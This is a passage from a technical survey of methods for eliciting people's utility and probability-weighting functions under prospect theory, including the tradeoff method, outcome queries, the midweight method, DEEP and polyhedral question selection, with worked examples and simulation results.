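Under expected utility, the first three methods, in which one option is certain, give utilities that differ from each other and are much higher than those from the last two. Under prospect theory with the standard parameters, the utilities from those three methods fall to between 0.44 and 0.53, close to the 0.47 from the last method.

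But it makes the fourth method disagree with the fifth, although the two had agreed before. The standard weights are 0.24 for a 17% chance and 0.34 for a 35% chance, and 0.24 / 0.34 is about 0.70. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that their students overweighted probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20 much less than Tversky and Kahneman's did. The choice of weights doesn't affect the fifth method because both options have the same probability, so its weight cancels.

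The study compared every pair of methods for two health states and three lengths of life, for a total of 60 comparisons. Under expected utility with every year worth the same, 44 of the differences were statistically significant. Under prospect theory, 33 were significant with the standard parameters and 15 with parameters fitted to these students.

The last figure overstates how well prospect theory does. For each student and each combination of health state and duration, the researchers adjusted four parameters to bring just five utilities together, so a better fit was almost inevitable. The result for the standard parameters is a fairer test, and it is much less impressive than the 2001 result. The corrected certainty equivalents now generally gave *higher* utilities than the corrected probability equivalents, so the standard correction had gone too far.

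One result fitted none of the theories. The first and third questions keep the same sure outcome fixed, so they should have led to the same number of healthy years. That implies an answer of 38 years to the third question, but the students' median answer was 46. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to whichever quantity they have to adjust. If so, some of the disagreement between methods does not come from probability weighting or loss aversion, and correcting for those will not remove it.

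### Comparing two gambles instead

If certainty causes much of the trouble, a program could stop offering sure outcomes. McCord and de Neufville proposed this in 1986. In a *lottery-equivalent* question, the person compares a fixed chance of x with a variable chance r of the best outcome, and both options otherwise give the worst. With a fixed chance of 35%, expected utility implies

r = 0.35 × u(x), so u(x) = r / 0.35

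The fourth question in the Murcia study had this form, and it agreed with the fifth under expected utility. The 2005 working paper therefore suggested that comparing two gambles and assuming expected utility might be an alternative to correcting answers with prospect theory. In the more cautious version published in 2007, the researchers wrote that the agreement depended on the near-absence of overweighting between 0.10 and 0.20, and they declined to recommend the method based on their findings alone.

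Their caution is justified, because the lottery equivalent can be as far off as the standard gamble, in the other direction. If a person weights probabilities with γ = 0.61 and treats every outcome as a gain, the correct formula is u(x) = w(r) / w(0.35). Someone whose underlying utility is 0.60 is then indifferent at r = 0.124, and the program records 0.124 / 0.35 = 0.35. A standard gamble query would record 0.79 for the same person, or 0.87 if they also took the sure outcome as their reference point.

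It also requires more precise answers, because dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in r. In the question about 38 years in state A, the middle half of the answers ranged only from 0.13 to 0.18, but the corresponding utilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.51.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility describes comparisons between gambles well when they are far from certainty, but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. Removing the sure outcome does not necessarily remove loss aversion, though, because gambles can act as reference points just as sure outcomes can. In Sprenger's 2010 experiment, students who started with a gamble on $30 or $10 were generally risk-averse when they considered replacing it with a gamble on $30 or nothing.

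*Equal Tails* (2015) proposes the smaller change of giving all the options in a comparison the same range of outcomes, so that no option is completely safe. In an experiment, certainty equivalents and lottery equivalents modified in this way gave results consistent with the tradeoff method, whose answers do not depend on probability weights.

### Correcting one person with another's parameters

Even if the correction is right on average, it may be wrong for the person the program is advising. One participant in the 2001 experiment said that 10 years for sure was as good as a 25% chance of 40 years, and gave the same answer when the question was reversed. Their two answers about 5 years also matched, at 10%. Expected utility predicts that such answers will match. The standard correction would change the utility of 10 years to 0.29 based on one answer and 0.17 based on the other, so the two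 would no longer agree.

The Murcia study shows how common such cases might be. The researchers gave every student the same median parameters and checked which version of which theory came closest to that student's answers. One of the two versions of expected utility came closest for 13% to 51% of the students, depending on the health state and duration. Even the average correction is uncertain. With the median parameters fitted for 24 years in state A, a stated probability of 0.90 becomes 0.74 instead of 0.65.

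Loss aversion varied most. The middle half of the λ estimates for the students spanned a range of about 1.5. If λ rises from 1.5 to 3 while the weighting functions keep their standard shape, the corrected utility for a stated 0.90 falls from 0.74 to 0.58. Some of the variation in these estimates must be noise, because each came from few answers, but a program has no better estimates unless it asks more questions.

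Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods with each person. If the results differ, the analyst should first check whether the difference would change the recommended decision. If it would, the best remedy is to resolve the inconsistency with the person. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard the average correction as a fallback for when nobody has the time or training to do this, but on their data it still does better than assuming expected utility for everyone.

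A program that keeps a feasible set can also correct each answer with a range of parameter values instead of a single one. Suppose it lets λ range from 1 to 3 and keeps the standard weighting functions. If the person takes the sure outcome at p = 0.90, the program sets the lower bound on its utility to 0.58. If the person takes the gamble, it sets the upper bound to 0.81. Both bounds are looser than those from the average correction, so the program will need more questions, and some uncertainty may remain however many it asks. But it will no longer exclude a person's true utility function just because they are more or less loss-averse than average.

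## Questions whose answers do not depend on probability weighting

A program that corrects a person's answers usually has to use parameters estimated from other people. The last of the five questions in the Murcia study needed no parameters, because the weights cancelled. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) had already based a complete method of measuring utility on this kind of cancellation.

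### The tradeoff method

In the *tradeoff method*, the program chooses a probability p, a starting outcome x₀ and two *reference outcomes*, R and r, with R the better of the two. (They have nothing to do with the reference point in prospect theory.) The person then names the outcome x₁ that makes these two gambles equally good:

- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

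The second gamble has the higher reference outcome, so x₁ has to exceed x₀ by enough to make up for the difference. The program then repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀, and the person names x₂. The probability and the reference outcomes stay the same throughout.

Suppose the person follows prospect theory, every outcome is a gain, and x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all better than R and r. The x in each gamble then ranks first and has the weight w(p), and the other outcome has the weight 1 − w(p). The first answer implies

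w(p)u(x₁) + (1 − w(p))u(r) = w(p)u(x₀) + (1 − w(p))u(R)

Moving the x terms to the left and the reference outcomes to the right gives

w(p)[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w(p))[u(R) − u(r)]

In the same way, the second answer gives

w(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w(p))[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by w(p), which is positive, leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

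Each further question adds another equal step in utility. After n answers, the program can set u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1 and assign the outcomes in between utilities of 1/n, 2/n and so on, without needing the value of w(p).

The weights still affect which outcomes the person names. Suppose two people both have the utility function u(x) = x^0.88, and the program uses p = 0.5, R = $60 and r = $20.

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
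|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | $100 | $146 | $194 | $243 |
| Weights probabilities with γ = 0.61 | $100 | $164 | $231 | $301 |

The second person asks for larger increases because an even chance of getting them has a weight of only 0.42. But the amounts in each row are equally spaced in utility, so a program that assigns them utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is correct for both people.

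The derivation requires the outcomes to keep the same rank order in every gamble, because rank determines the weights. R and r must therefore both lie below the whole series or both above it. The outcomes in the series must also be all gains or all losses.

The method can even cope with a reference point that moves with the question, provided the person compares the gambles event by event. If the person starts from the gamble on x₀ and R, switching to the other gamble brings a gain in one event and a loss in the other. With the weights and the loss-aversion factor λ from the correction formula for probability equivalents, indifference means

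w⁺(p)[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = λw⁻(1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand side is again the same in every question, so the steps are still equal.

The program also does not need to state a probability. It can use a phrase such as "if the operation succeeds" or "probably", as long as the person gives that phrase the same weight each time.

### Years of life and amounts of money

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on 54 economics PhD students, psychology undergraduates and medical residents. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations before anyone could tell which disease it was. With the first disease, the common operation gave them five more years of life and the new one gave two. With the second disease, the common operation gave six years in the first question, and participants said how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations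 to be equally good. Their answer replaced the six years in the next question.

The researchers analysed the answers of 41 people. They dropped nine who had left out answers or preferred fewer years to more, and another four for whom no lifespan was long enough to be an answer to the last question. On average, the series ran 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The last step of 8.4 years was therefore worth about as much as the first step of 5.3 years.

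In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on who won an election. The series started at 100,000 German marks or Dutch guilders, with 10,000 and 80,000 as the reference outcomes. The researchers analysed the choices of 36 participants.

After the tradeoff questions, the participants gave certainty equivalents for even-chance gambles over the same range, and most also gave probability equivalents. In the first two rows of the table, 0 is the lowest amount in the person's series and 1 is the highest.

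| | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint in utility, from tradeoff questions | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Midpoint in utility, from certainty equivalents | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Probability equivalent of the tradeoff midpoint | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Under expected utility, the first two rows would match and the last would be 0.50. A program that relied on certainty or probability equivalents would estimate a more sharply curved utility for years of life than for money. The tradeoff questions give almost the same curvature for both. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people were more risk-averse about their lifespan because they deviated further from expected utility, not because their utility was more curved.

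The difference in curvature between years and money was only 0.02 in the tradeoff questions, compared with 0.07 for certainty equivalents and 0.14 for probability equivalents. Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The samples are too small to prove that the curvature was equal in the tradeoff questions, and the researchers call the match a coincidence of the amounts they used.

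Probability weighting cannot be the whole explanation. The first step of each series has a utility of 0.25, and someone with the standard weighting function for gains would give it a probability equivalent of about 0.18. The average answers were 0.54 for years and 0.36 for money. Adding loss aversion with the standard parameters raises the prediction to 0.42, which is between the two averages. Wakker and Deneffe also point to the extra attention people give to whatever they have to adjust, which in a probability-equivalent question is the risk. The tradeoff questions have a similar bias towards amounts, but it is the same in every question, so it does not change the spacing of the steps.

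A weakness of the method is that participants can answer with a simple rule instead of considering their preferences. Sixteen participants added the same amount at every step, which implies that each additional year or guilder was worth the same to them. That may be true, or they may have added a constant because it was an easy way to get through the questionnaire.

### Why the method cannot aim

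To decide whether to sell the textbook, the student only needs to know whether u($30) is above or below 0.7. Suppose the student's utility function is u(x) = (x/80)^0.52, which gives $30 a utility of 0.6. A tradeoff series from $0 might run $11, $40 and $88. This places the utility of $30 between one and two steps and that of $80 between two and three. After three difficult questions, u($30) could still be anywhere from one third to 1, so the student can't yet tell whether to sell.

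Hines explains why this is typical. The program sets the step size only indirectly, through R, r and p, and cannot control where the steps fall. Until the series passes the best outcome, the program also has no upper limit on the utilities beyond the last step, so it cannot compute a useful minimax regret. If the steps are too large, it has to start again with smaller ones. To place an outcome of 75 between 74 and 76, it might have to step up from zero one unit at a time.

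A restart need not waste all the earlier answers, although Hines says it does. Each answer gives a linear equation between utilities, so a linear program could combine the old equations with the new ones. This would still not provide a way to ask about the outcome that matters.

### Asking for the outcome halfway between two others

Hines and Larson keep the idea of cancelling the weights but let the program choose where to look. Their *outcome query* starts from two outcomes whose utilities are known, s and the better outcome t. The person names the outcome v that makes these gambles equally good:

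- t with probability p, otherwise s
- v with probability 1 − p, otherwise s

Under prospect theory, this means

w(p)u(t) + (1 − w(p))u(s) = w(1 − p)u(v) + (1 − w(1 − p))u(s)

Subtracting u(s) from both sides gives

w(p)[u(t) − u(s)] = w(1 − p)[u(v) − u(s)]

and therefore

u(v) = u(s) + [w(p) / w(1 − p)] × [u(t) − u(s)]

The weights appear only as a ratio. If the program finds the probability p* at which this ratio is one half, the utility of v is midway between those of s and t. Other ratios would also work, but one half guarantees that each answer halves the utility gap.

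For someone who does not weight probabilities, p*/(1 − p*) = 1/2, so p* is 1/3. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula, w(p) and w(1 − p) have the same denominator, and the ratio simplifies to (p/(1 − p))^γ. Setting this to one half gives

p*/(1 − p*) = 2^(−1/γ)

At γ = 0.61, the right-hand side is 0.321, so p* = 0.321/1.321 = 0.243. At γ = 0.71, p* is 0.27. A program that instead used 1/3 for a person with γ = 0.61 would record a utility of 0.50 for an outcome whose utility is 0.66.

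### Finding p*

The program finds p* with *configuration queries*, which do not require a formula for w. It first looks for an outcome z that is as far above the best outcome in utility as the best is above the worst, so u(z) = 2 on the usual scale. This takes two tradeoff questions, with reference outcomes R and r that are both better than the best outcome.

In the first question, the person names the probability p of the reference outcomes at which these gambles are equally good:

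- R with probability p, otherwise the worst outcome
- r with probability p, otherwise the best outcome

If the person names a probability instead of an outcome, the first step runs exactly from the worst outcome to the best. The program then keeps that probability, replaces the worst outcome with the best, and asks the person which outcome should replace the best. The answer, z, is higher in utility than the best outcome by the same step. If z is better than r, the rank order has changed, and the program has to start again with better reference outcomes.

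Next, the program picks a trial probability q and offers a choice:

- z with probability q, otherwise the worst outcome
- the best outcome with probability 1 − q, otherwise the worst outcome

The first gamble is worth 2w(q) and the second w(1 − q). If the person takes the first, w(q)/w(1 − q) is above one half, so q is too high. If they take the second, q is too low. Since w rises with the probability, the ratio rises with q, and the program can halve the range after each choice. After ten choices, the program's estimate of p* is within 0.0005.

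Hines suggests that a program which finds p* = 1/3 could go back to standard gamble queries, because in both Tversky and Kahneman's formula and Prelec's this value occurs only without weighting. This is unsafe for other weighting functions. Someone who gives a one-third chance a weight of 0.195 and a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.39 also has a p* of 1/3. *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk* (Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem, 2016) lists a two-parameter formula that allows this pattern. With that formula, a standard gamble would record a utility of 0.87 for an outcome whose underlying utility is 0.60.

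### The textbook once more

Suppose the program has found that the student's p* is 0.243. It starts with $0 and $80, and asks the student for the amount that would make a 76% chance of getting it as good as a 24% chance of $80. It then uses each answer in the next question.

| Known outcomes | Student's answer | Utility of the answer | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $80 | $21 | 0.50 | u($30) is at least 0.50 |
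| $21 and $80 | $46 | 0.75 | u($30) is at most 0.75 |
| $21 and $46 | $32 | 0.625 | u($30) is at most 0.625 |

The utility of $30 is now certain to be below 0.7, so the program recommends consigning the book. With standard gamble queries, it recommended that the same student sell the book and guaranteed that this advice was right.

### Simulated users

Hines and Larson tested the method on simulated people with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. They drew 8 outcomes at random between 0 and 500 and selected 27 decisions so that the initial minimax regret would be high. They repeated each experiment 60 times with up to 20 outcome queries.

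To choose a query, the program fitted a curve of the form x^α to the utilities it already knew. It used the curve to predict the answer to each possible query and asked the one with the lowest predicted minimax regret. If it predicted no improvement from any query, it used a backup rule that averages over the possible answers. Minimax regret fell noticeably faster than with randomly chosen outcome queries. Actual regret started between 0.05 and 0.1 and was typically around 0.01 by the fifth query.

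These counts leave out the configuration queries, which averaged 14 per person. The main experiment used 351 outcome queries, or about six per run, so finding p* took more questions than learning utilities.

The omission matters most in the comparison with standard gambles. For simulated people who maximised expected utility, outcome queries reduced minimax regret faster than standard gamble queries, both when the program chose its questions at random and when it chose them carefully. If these people were known not to weight probabilities, the program could skip configuration and use p* = 1/3, but there would then be no reason to avoid standard gambles. The comparison is also uneven because an outcome query requires an exact amount instead of a choice, and an exact amount carries more information and takes more effort to give.

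The researchers also checked whether the method depends on the shape of the person's utility function. Their first alternative, 0.5x^0.88, is x^0.88 on a different scale, so it implies the same choices and answers and does not test this. The slightly slower progress they report must come from the random draws or the way the program fits its curve.

Their second alternative, log(x + 1), is a real test because it differs greatly from x^0.88. The outcome midway in utility between 0 and 500 is about 21 with the logarithm, compared with about 227 with x^0.88. Hines and Larson again report comparable results, although their prediction rule assumes a power curve.

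Hines later ran larger simulations with 100 people, 50 outcomes and 25 decisions. The program asked ten configuration queries, then outcome queries until minimax regret was at most 0.01. The table shows how many outcome queries it needed for people with the utility function x^0.88.

| Rule for choosing the next query | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the largest gap | 18.2 | 15 |
| Current solution | 13.5 | 12 |
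| Lowest predicted regret | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Lowest expected regret (the backup rule) | 15.5 | 14 |

The fastest rule was also the least robust. When Hines drew the utilities at random, so that they followed no smooth curve, it failed to finish for anyone even after 100 queries, while the backup rule needed only 16.8 on average. A bad guess about the curve can make the program ask useless questions indefinitely. Real utility functions are probably closer to a smooth curve than to random numbers, so the fast rule may be worth using if the program can switch to the backup rule when progress stops.

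### Harder questions

Wakker and Deneffe found that people had more trouble understanding tradeoff questions than questions with a sure outcome, but expected this to improve with practice. Outcome queries also involve two gambles and require an exact answer. Hines proposes replacing each one with a series of simple choices. In the textbook example, finding the three amounts to the nearest dollar would take up to 7, 6 and 5 choices, or 18 in total, after the configuration queries.

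Perny and colleagues simplify the questions by finding the probability whose weight is one half, which is 0.5 without weighting and about 0.65 at γ = 0.61. The program first uses the tradeoff method to find three outcomes equally spaced in utility. The person then names the probability of the highest outcome that makes a gamble between the highest and lowest as good as getting the middle one for sure. Any later gamble that gives its better outcome this probability has a certainty equivalent midway in utility between its two outcomes. In their simulation, the resulting utility curve was indistinguishable from the one they obtained with the tradeoff method.

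But the simulated person had no loss aversion, and the step that finds the probability is a probability-equivalent question. If a real person takes the sure outcome as the reference point, the standard parameters imply an answer of about 0.79 instead of 0.65. A probability of 0.79 has a decision weight of 0.60, so every supposed midpoint would be too high. Hines and Larson's questions are harder to answer, but none of them includes a sure outcome.

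### Errors that carry over

In Hines's simulations, ten configuration queries were enough for the usual weighting formulas. The ratio that should be one half was within 0.002 of that value for all 500 people with Tversky and Kahneman's formula, and within 0.02 with Prelec's. For randomly drawn weighting functions, the ratio was right on average but could be off by 0.11, so some people would need two or three more queries.

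Real people would do worse, because the last few choices are between gambles that are almost equally good. Suppose the student's answers lead to a p* of 0.28 instead of 0.243. The ratio is then 0.56, so the program records an outcome with a utility of 0.56 as 0.50. It uses that outcome in the next question and records an outcome with a utility of 0.81 as 0.75. More outcome queries cannot average out this error, because they all use the same p*.

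Hines and Larson suggest using a lower and an upper bound on p* when people cannot answer precisely enough. At the lower bound, the ratio is at most one half, so the person's answer lies at or below the midpoint in utility; at the upper bound, the answer lies at or above the midpoint. Asking both versions brackets the midpoint without any assumption about the weighting function, but it requires twice as many questions and gives looser bounds.

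Random errors in individual answers also carry over to later ones. Wakker and Deneffe expected the error in the ninth outcome of a tradeoff series to be about three times as large as in the first. But Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, showed that when the program fixes the utilities of both ends at 0 and 1, the variance of the utility at step i of an n-step series is proportional to i(1 − i/n). This variance is greatest in the middle of the series, where it grows in proportion to the series' length.

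Errors build up less when gaps are halved, because only half of the error in each endpoint carries over to the new midpoint. Blavatskyy concluded that, for a large number of outcomes, the most efficient method is to find the probability with a weight of one half and then use certainty equivalents to halve the gaps, as Perny and colleagues later proposed. This method is best for 19 or more outcomes if all types of question are equally prone to error and the probability in the tradeoff questions has a weight of at most one half. The experiments with people that Blavatskyy reviewed used tradeoff series of only four to six steps.

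### Outcomes better than the best

Hines and Larson assume that outcomes form a continuum and that both outcomes and utility can grow without limit. The student's z would be about $303, and both reference outcomes would have to be higher. If utility is log(x + 1) and the best outcome is $500, z is about $251,000. We may learn little about how a person values $30 from their answers about such sums. For years of life, z may not exist, as the four people without a long enough lifespan in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment illustrate.

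The method works with any three outcomes that start from the worst and are equally spaced in utility, so it does not need an outcome above the best one. The highest of the three then has twice the utility of the middle one, and the program can find p* by comparing gambles on those two. For the student, the three might be $0, $10 and $38, with reference outcomes between $38 and $80.

The need for a continuum of outcomes is harder to avoid, because the person must be able to name an outcome with any utility between those of two others. People can do this for money and length of life, but there may be no outcome halfway between catching a connection and missing it.

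### Untested on people

Hines, Larson, and Perny and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated people who made no mistakes. Hines left experiments with people to future work and named inconsistent answers as the main practical problem. If a person's answers start to contradict one another once the program has narrowed the utilities to a certain point, it cannot reduce minimax regret any further. Research on choosing questions under prospect theory continues, for example in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026).

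In 2004, Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues measured the utilities of eight gains and eleven losses with the method that Blavatskyy recommends. This is the closest evidence from people, and it shows that they can at least answer questions of this general kind. It is still unknown whether they can answer configuration queries precisely enough, and a program might have to repeat the queries. Wakker and Deneffe's participants deviated further from expected utility for years of life than for money, so a p* that the program found with questions about money may be wrong for a medical decision.

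## What choices alone can identify

Hines and Larson's questions measure the utility function u but leave the weighting function w unknown. A program also needs w to predict what a person will choose, or to reinterpret standard gamble answers that a clinic collected years ago. Whether it can infer w depends on the kind of question. With some kinds, two very different pairs of u and w can produce exactly the same answers, and asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish them.

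### Standard gambles fit every utility function

A standard gamble query compares u(x) with w(p). If f is any increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, replacing u(x) with f(u(x)) and w(p) with f(w(p)) leaves every answer the same, because f(u(x)) is above f(w(p)) exactly when u(x) is above w(p). A suitable f turns u into any other increasing utility function that runs from 0 to 1. So if w could be anything, standard gambles show only that the person prefers more money to less.

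Suppose the student with the textbook gives the probability equivalents in the second column. The other columns show three ways to read them.

| Sure amount | Probability equivalent | Utility without weighting | Utility with γ = 0.61 | Utility if every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.125 |
| $30 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| $50 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.78 | 0.625 |

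For the last column to be right, the person must be strongly pessimistic, since a 79% chance would have a weight of only 0.375. But the weights rise with the probability and are consistent with the answers. If the book has a 70% chance of selling, a program that maximises expected utility will sell it for $30 under the first reading and consign it under the other two.

### One prize or two

The program could vary the prize as well as the probability. It could ask, for example, whether the student prefers a 40% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $80, with nothing otherwise. If u($0) = 0, each gamble is worth w(p)u(x), and the answers now reveal much more. They still leave one number open. For any positive k,

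w(p)^k × u(x)^k = [w(p)u(x)]^k

and the right-hand side ranks gambles exactly as w(p)u(x) does. So the program can raise both functions to the same power without changing any answer.

Raising w(p) and u(x) to the same power is the only way to change their shapes without changing the choices. The logarithm of the product w(p)u(x) is the sum ln w(p) + ln u(x), so the choices reveal equal steps in ln u(x), much as the tradeoff method reveals equal steps in u(x). They don't reveal the size of the steps, and multiplying both logarithms by k raises w(p) and u(x) to the power k.

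The advice can depend on this one unknown number. Suppose one student has the utility function u(x) = (x/80)^0.52 and weights probabilities with γ = 0.61. A second student values every dollar equally, so u(x) = x/80, and each of their weights is the first student's weight raised to the power 1/0.52. An even chance has a weight of 0.42 for the first student and 0.19 for the second. The two students make the same choices among gambles with a single prize. For example, both value an even chance of $80 at $15. But $30 has a utility of 0.60 for the first student and 0.375 for the second, while consigning the book with a 50% chance of selling it for $80 has an expected utility of 0.5 for both. To maximise expected utility, the first student should sell the book to the store for $30 and the second should consign it.

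Adding a second non-zero prize distinguishes the two students. If the losing side of the coin pays $20 instead of nothing, the gamble is worth about $41 to the first student and $31 to the second. The smaller prize has the weight 1 − w(p), and raising w(p) to the power k does not raise 1 − w(p) to the same power unless k = 1. Gambles with two non-zero prizes can therefore identify both the utility function and the weighting function, except for the zero and unit of utility. This relies on the rule that the weights in a gamble on gains add up to 1, which the program takes from the theory rather than learning from the person.

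Assuming a formula for the probability weighting curve can also fix the value of k, without any evidence for that value. Prelec's one-parameter curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, and raising it to a power other than 1 would move the crossing point. A program that assumes this curve will therefore settle on a single value of k even if it asks only about single prizes. With the two-parameter version, exp(−δ(−ln p)^α), those questions cannot determine k, because raising the curve to the power k multiplies δ by k.

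*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* lists studies in which the estimated exponent of the utility function for gains ranges from 0.37 to 0.89. If $200 has a utility of 1, then $100 has a utility of 0.77 with the lowest exponent and 0.54 with the highest. The studies used different people and different sums, which must explain part of the spread. The choice of weighting curve also matters, though less. Wu and Gonzalez's exponent is 0.52 with Tversky and Kahneman's curve and 0.48 with Prelec's.

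### Utility first, weights second

The cleanest way to get both functions is to measure utility with questions in which the weights cancel, and then use the known utilities to measure the weights. Mohammed Abdellaoui published a method of this kind in 2000. It has two steps:

1. The tradeoff method produces a series of outcomes x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that are equally spaced in utility.
2. For each outcome xᵢ between the two ends, the person names the probability pᵢ at which a gamble on xₙ and x₀ is exactly as good as xᵢ for sure.

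With u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1, the utility of xᵢ is i/n, so the second step gives w(pᵢ) = i/n. If n = 4, a person who does not weight probabilities will name 25%, 50% and 75%, while a person with γ = 0.61 will name about 18%, 65% and 93%. The method assumes no formula for u or w.

Abdellaoui's results were close to Tversky and Kahneman's. When he fitted their formulas to his data, γ was 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses, and the exponents of utility were 0.89 and 0.92. Under a more flexible weighting formula, people gave losses more weight than gains at the same probability. For an even chance, the estimates imply a weight of about 0.46 for a loss and 0.39 for a gain.

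Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker's *midweight method* (2011) needs only three outcomes that are equally spaced in utility. For the student, these might be $0, $10 and $38. Suppose the program wants the probability whose weight is halfway between the weights of a and b, where a is the smaller. The person names the probability q that makes these gambles equally good:

- $38 with probability a, $10 with probability b − a, otherwise nothing
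- $38 with probability q, otherwise nothing

Let the utilities of the three outcomes be 0, 1 and 2. The first gamble is worth 2w(a) + [w(b) − w(a)], which equals w(a) + w(b), and the second is worth 2w(q). If the person is indifferent between them, w(q) is the average of w(a) and w(b).

The program starts with a = 0 and b = 1, so the student says what chance of $38 is as good as $10 for sure. Perny and colleagues use this question to find the probability with a weight of one half, which is 65% if γ is 0.61. Next, the student compares a 65% chance of $10 with a chance of $38 and answers 18%, which has a weight of one quarter. The program can keep halving the gaps as long as the person is willing to answer, whereas Abdellaoui's method needs another outcome in the series for each additional point on the weighting curve.

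The midweight method also works for events whose probabilities nobody knows. In van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment, people preferred known probabilities to unknown ones when the event was moderately or very likely, but preferred unknown probabilities when it was unlikely.

Both methods ask for probability equivalents of sure outcomes, so loss aversion can push the answers too high. In the midweight method, this bias enters with the first question, and later questions build on that answer. Errors in the utility series also carry over.

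### Three parameters in three minutes

It is hard for someone filling in an online survey to say exactly when they are indifferent. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues instead use simple choices between two gambles. They assume that a person's preferences have only three parameters: α in Prelec's weighting curve, an exponent σ for the curvature of utility, and the loss-aversion factor λ. For simplicity, they take α and σ to be the same for gains and losses.

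Their method, called DEEP, treats the parameters as uncertain and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from a bell-shaped prior distribution of the three parameters across the population, cut off at implausible values. For instance, λ has to lie between 0 and 10.
2. It asks about the pair of gambles whose answer should add the most information, given the person's answers so far.
3. It updates the distribution, allowing for mistakes. The probability of choosing the better gamble rises with the difference in value along the same S-shaped curve that Chen and Liu use, except that the values come from prospect theory.
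4. After the study, it estimates everyone's parameters together. This is a *hierarchical* model, because the average person and the variation between people are themselves unknown, and the program learns them from the data.

The last step pulls each person's estimate towards the average, more strongly when their answers are few or erratic. To avoid delays during the survey, the researchers worked out all possible paths of questions in advance and stored them in a table.

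In an online experiment, Toubia and colleagues compared DEEP with a standard method that takes about as long, in which people work through lists of choices. They then used the estimates from each method to predict how much participants would pay for new gambles. DEEP's predictions were significantly more accurate, and the questions took about three minutes on average.

That is an impressive result for three minutes, and unlike most methods in this field, DEEP was tested on real people, who make mistakes. But the result does not show that DEEP separates utility from weights correctly. Different pairs of utility and weighting functions can predict nearly the same prices, and a program needs the right pair to maximise expected utility. Pulling estimates towards the average also helps least for unusual people.

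### Shrinking a joint set of functions

In the November 2026 paper that lists the earlier estimates, Sainan Zhang, Erick Delage and Huifu Xu keep a feasible set instead of using formulas. Each member of the set combines a value function with separate weighting functions for gains and losses. They developed the method to work out how much cash a firm must add to a risky position before a person with partly known preferences will accept it. The program calculates this amount for the least favourable combination still in the set, so it guards against the worst case, as minimax regret does.

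Prospect theory multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so each answer gives an inequality between products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. Zhang, Delage and Xu avoid this problem by restricting the questions to four types, each a choice between a sure amount and a gamble.

| Question | Sure amount | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Loss question | A loss | The largest loss or nothing |
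| Gain question | A gain | The largest gain or nothing |
| Ratio question | Nothing | The largest gain or the largest loss |
| Mixed question | An amount between the two outcomes of the gamble | A gain or a loss |

In a gain question, we can set the value of the largest gain to 1, so the answer compares a weight with a value and involves no products. Loss questions work the same way. These questions leave gains and losses on separate scales, so doubling the value of every loss would not change any answer to them. The ratio questions connect the scales. If the person is indifferent when the chance of the largest gain is p, the value of that gain relative to the largest loss is w⁻(1 − p) / w⁺(p).

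Mixed questions then refine the whole value function. They would bring the products back, so the program treats its best estimates of the weights from the earlier questions as exact.

To choose a question, the program uses the *polyhedral method*, which comes from market research. It describes each function by a series of straight segments, and the unknowns are the amounts by which the function rises over each one. Every answer is a linear inequality, so the feasible set is a many-sided solid, a polyhedron, in a space with one dimension for each unknown. For each new gain or loss question, the program does the following:

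1. It finds the *analytic centre* of the polyhedron, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances from all the faces. This keeps it well away from every face.
2. It finds the direction in which the polyhedron is longest.
3. It looks for a question whose answer will cut the polyhedron through the centre and, as far as possible, across that direction.

A person whose functions lay exactly at the centre would be indifferent between the two options, so the program cannot predict the answer. Mixed questions follow the same three steps, except that only the value function is still unknown.

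The researchers tested the method on one simulated person who made no mistakes, had an S-shaped value function and gave small probabilities too much weight. After 50 questions about gains, 50 about losses, 50 that mixed the two and a few ratio questions, the program predicted up to 98% of the person's choices in new questions.

Easy questions inflate that figure. In each new question, the researchers drew a sure amount and the two outcomes of a gamble from the same range. If the draws were independent, the sure amount was better than both outcomes or worse than both in two thirds of the questions, and a program needs only the rule that more is better to get those right. Two mistakes in 100 then mean about 94% correct on the questions that require knowledge of the person. This is still good, but 150 questions is a lot.

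When the program in the simulation wrongly assumed expected utility, the feasible set no longer contained the person's true value function by the time the program had asked 40 questions, and the program overestimated how much cash the position needed.

Gain questions and loss questions are both standard gamble queries. In loss questions, the worst outcome is the largest loss and the best is losing nothing. Neither type can separate values from weights. For example, the simulated person has a concave value function for gains and gives an even chance a weight of 0.50. Someone who values gains in proportion to their size and gives an even chance a weight of 0.33 can answer every gain question the same way. The researchers require the value function to be concave for gains, but this doesn't rule out the second person, because a straight line also meets the requirement.

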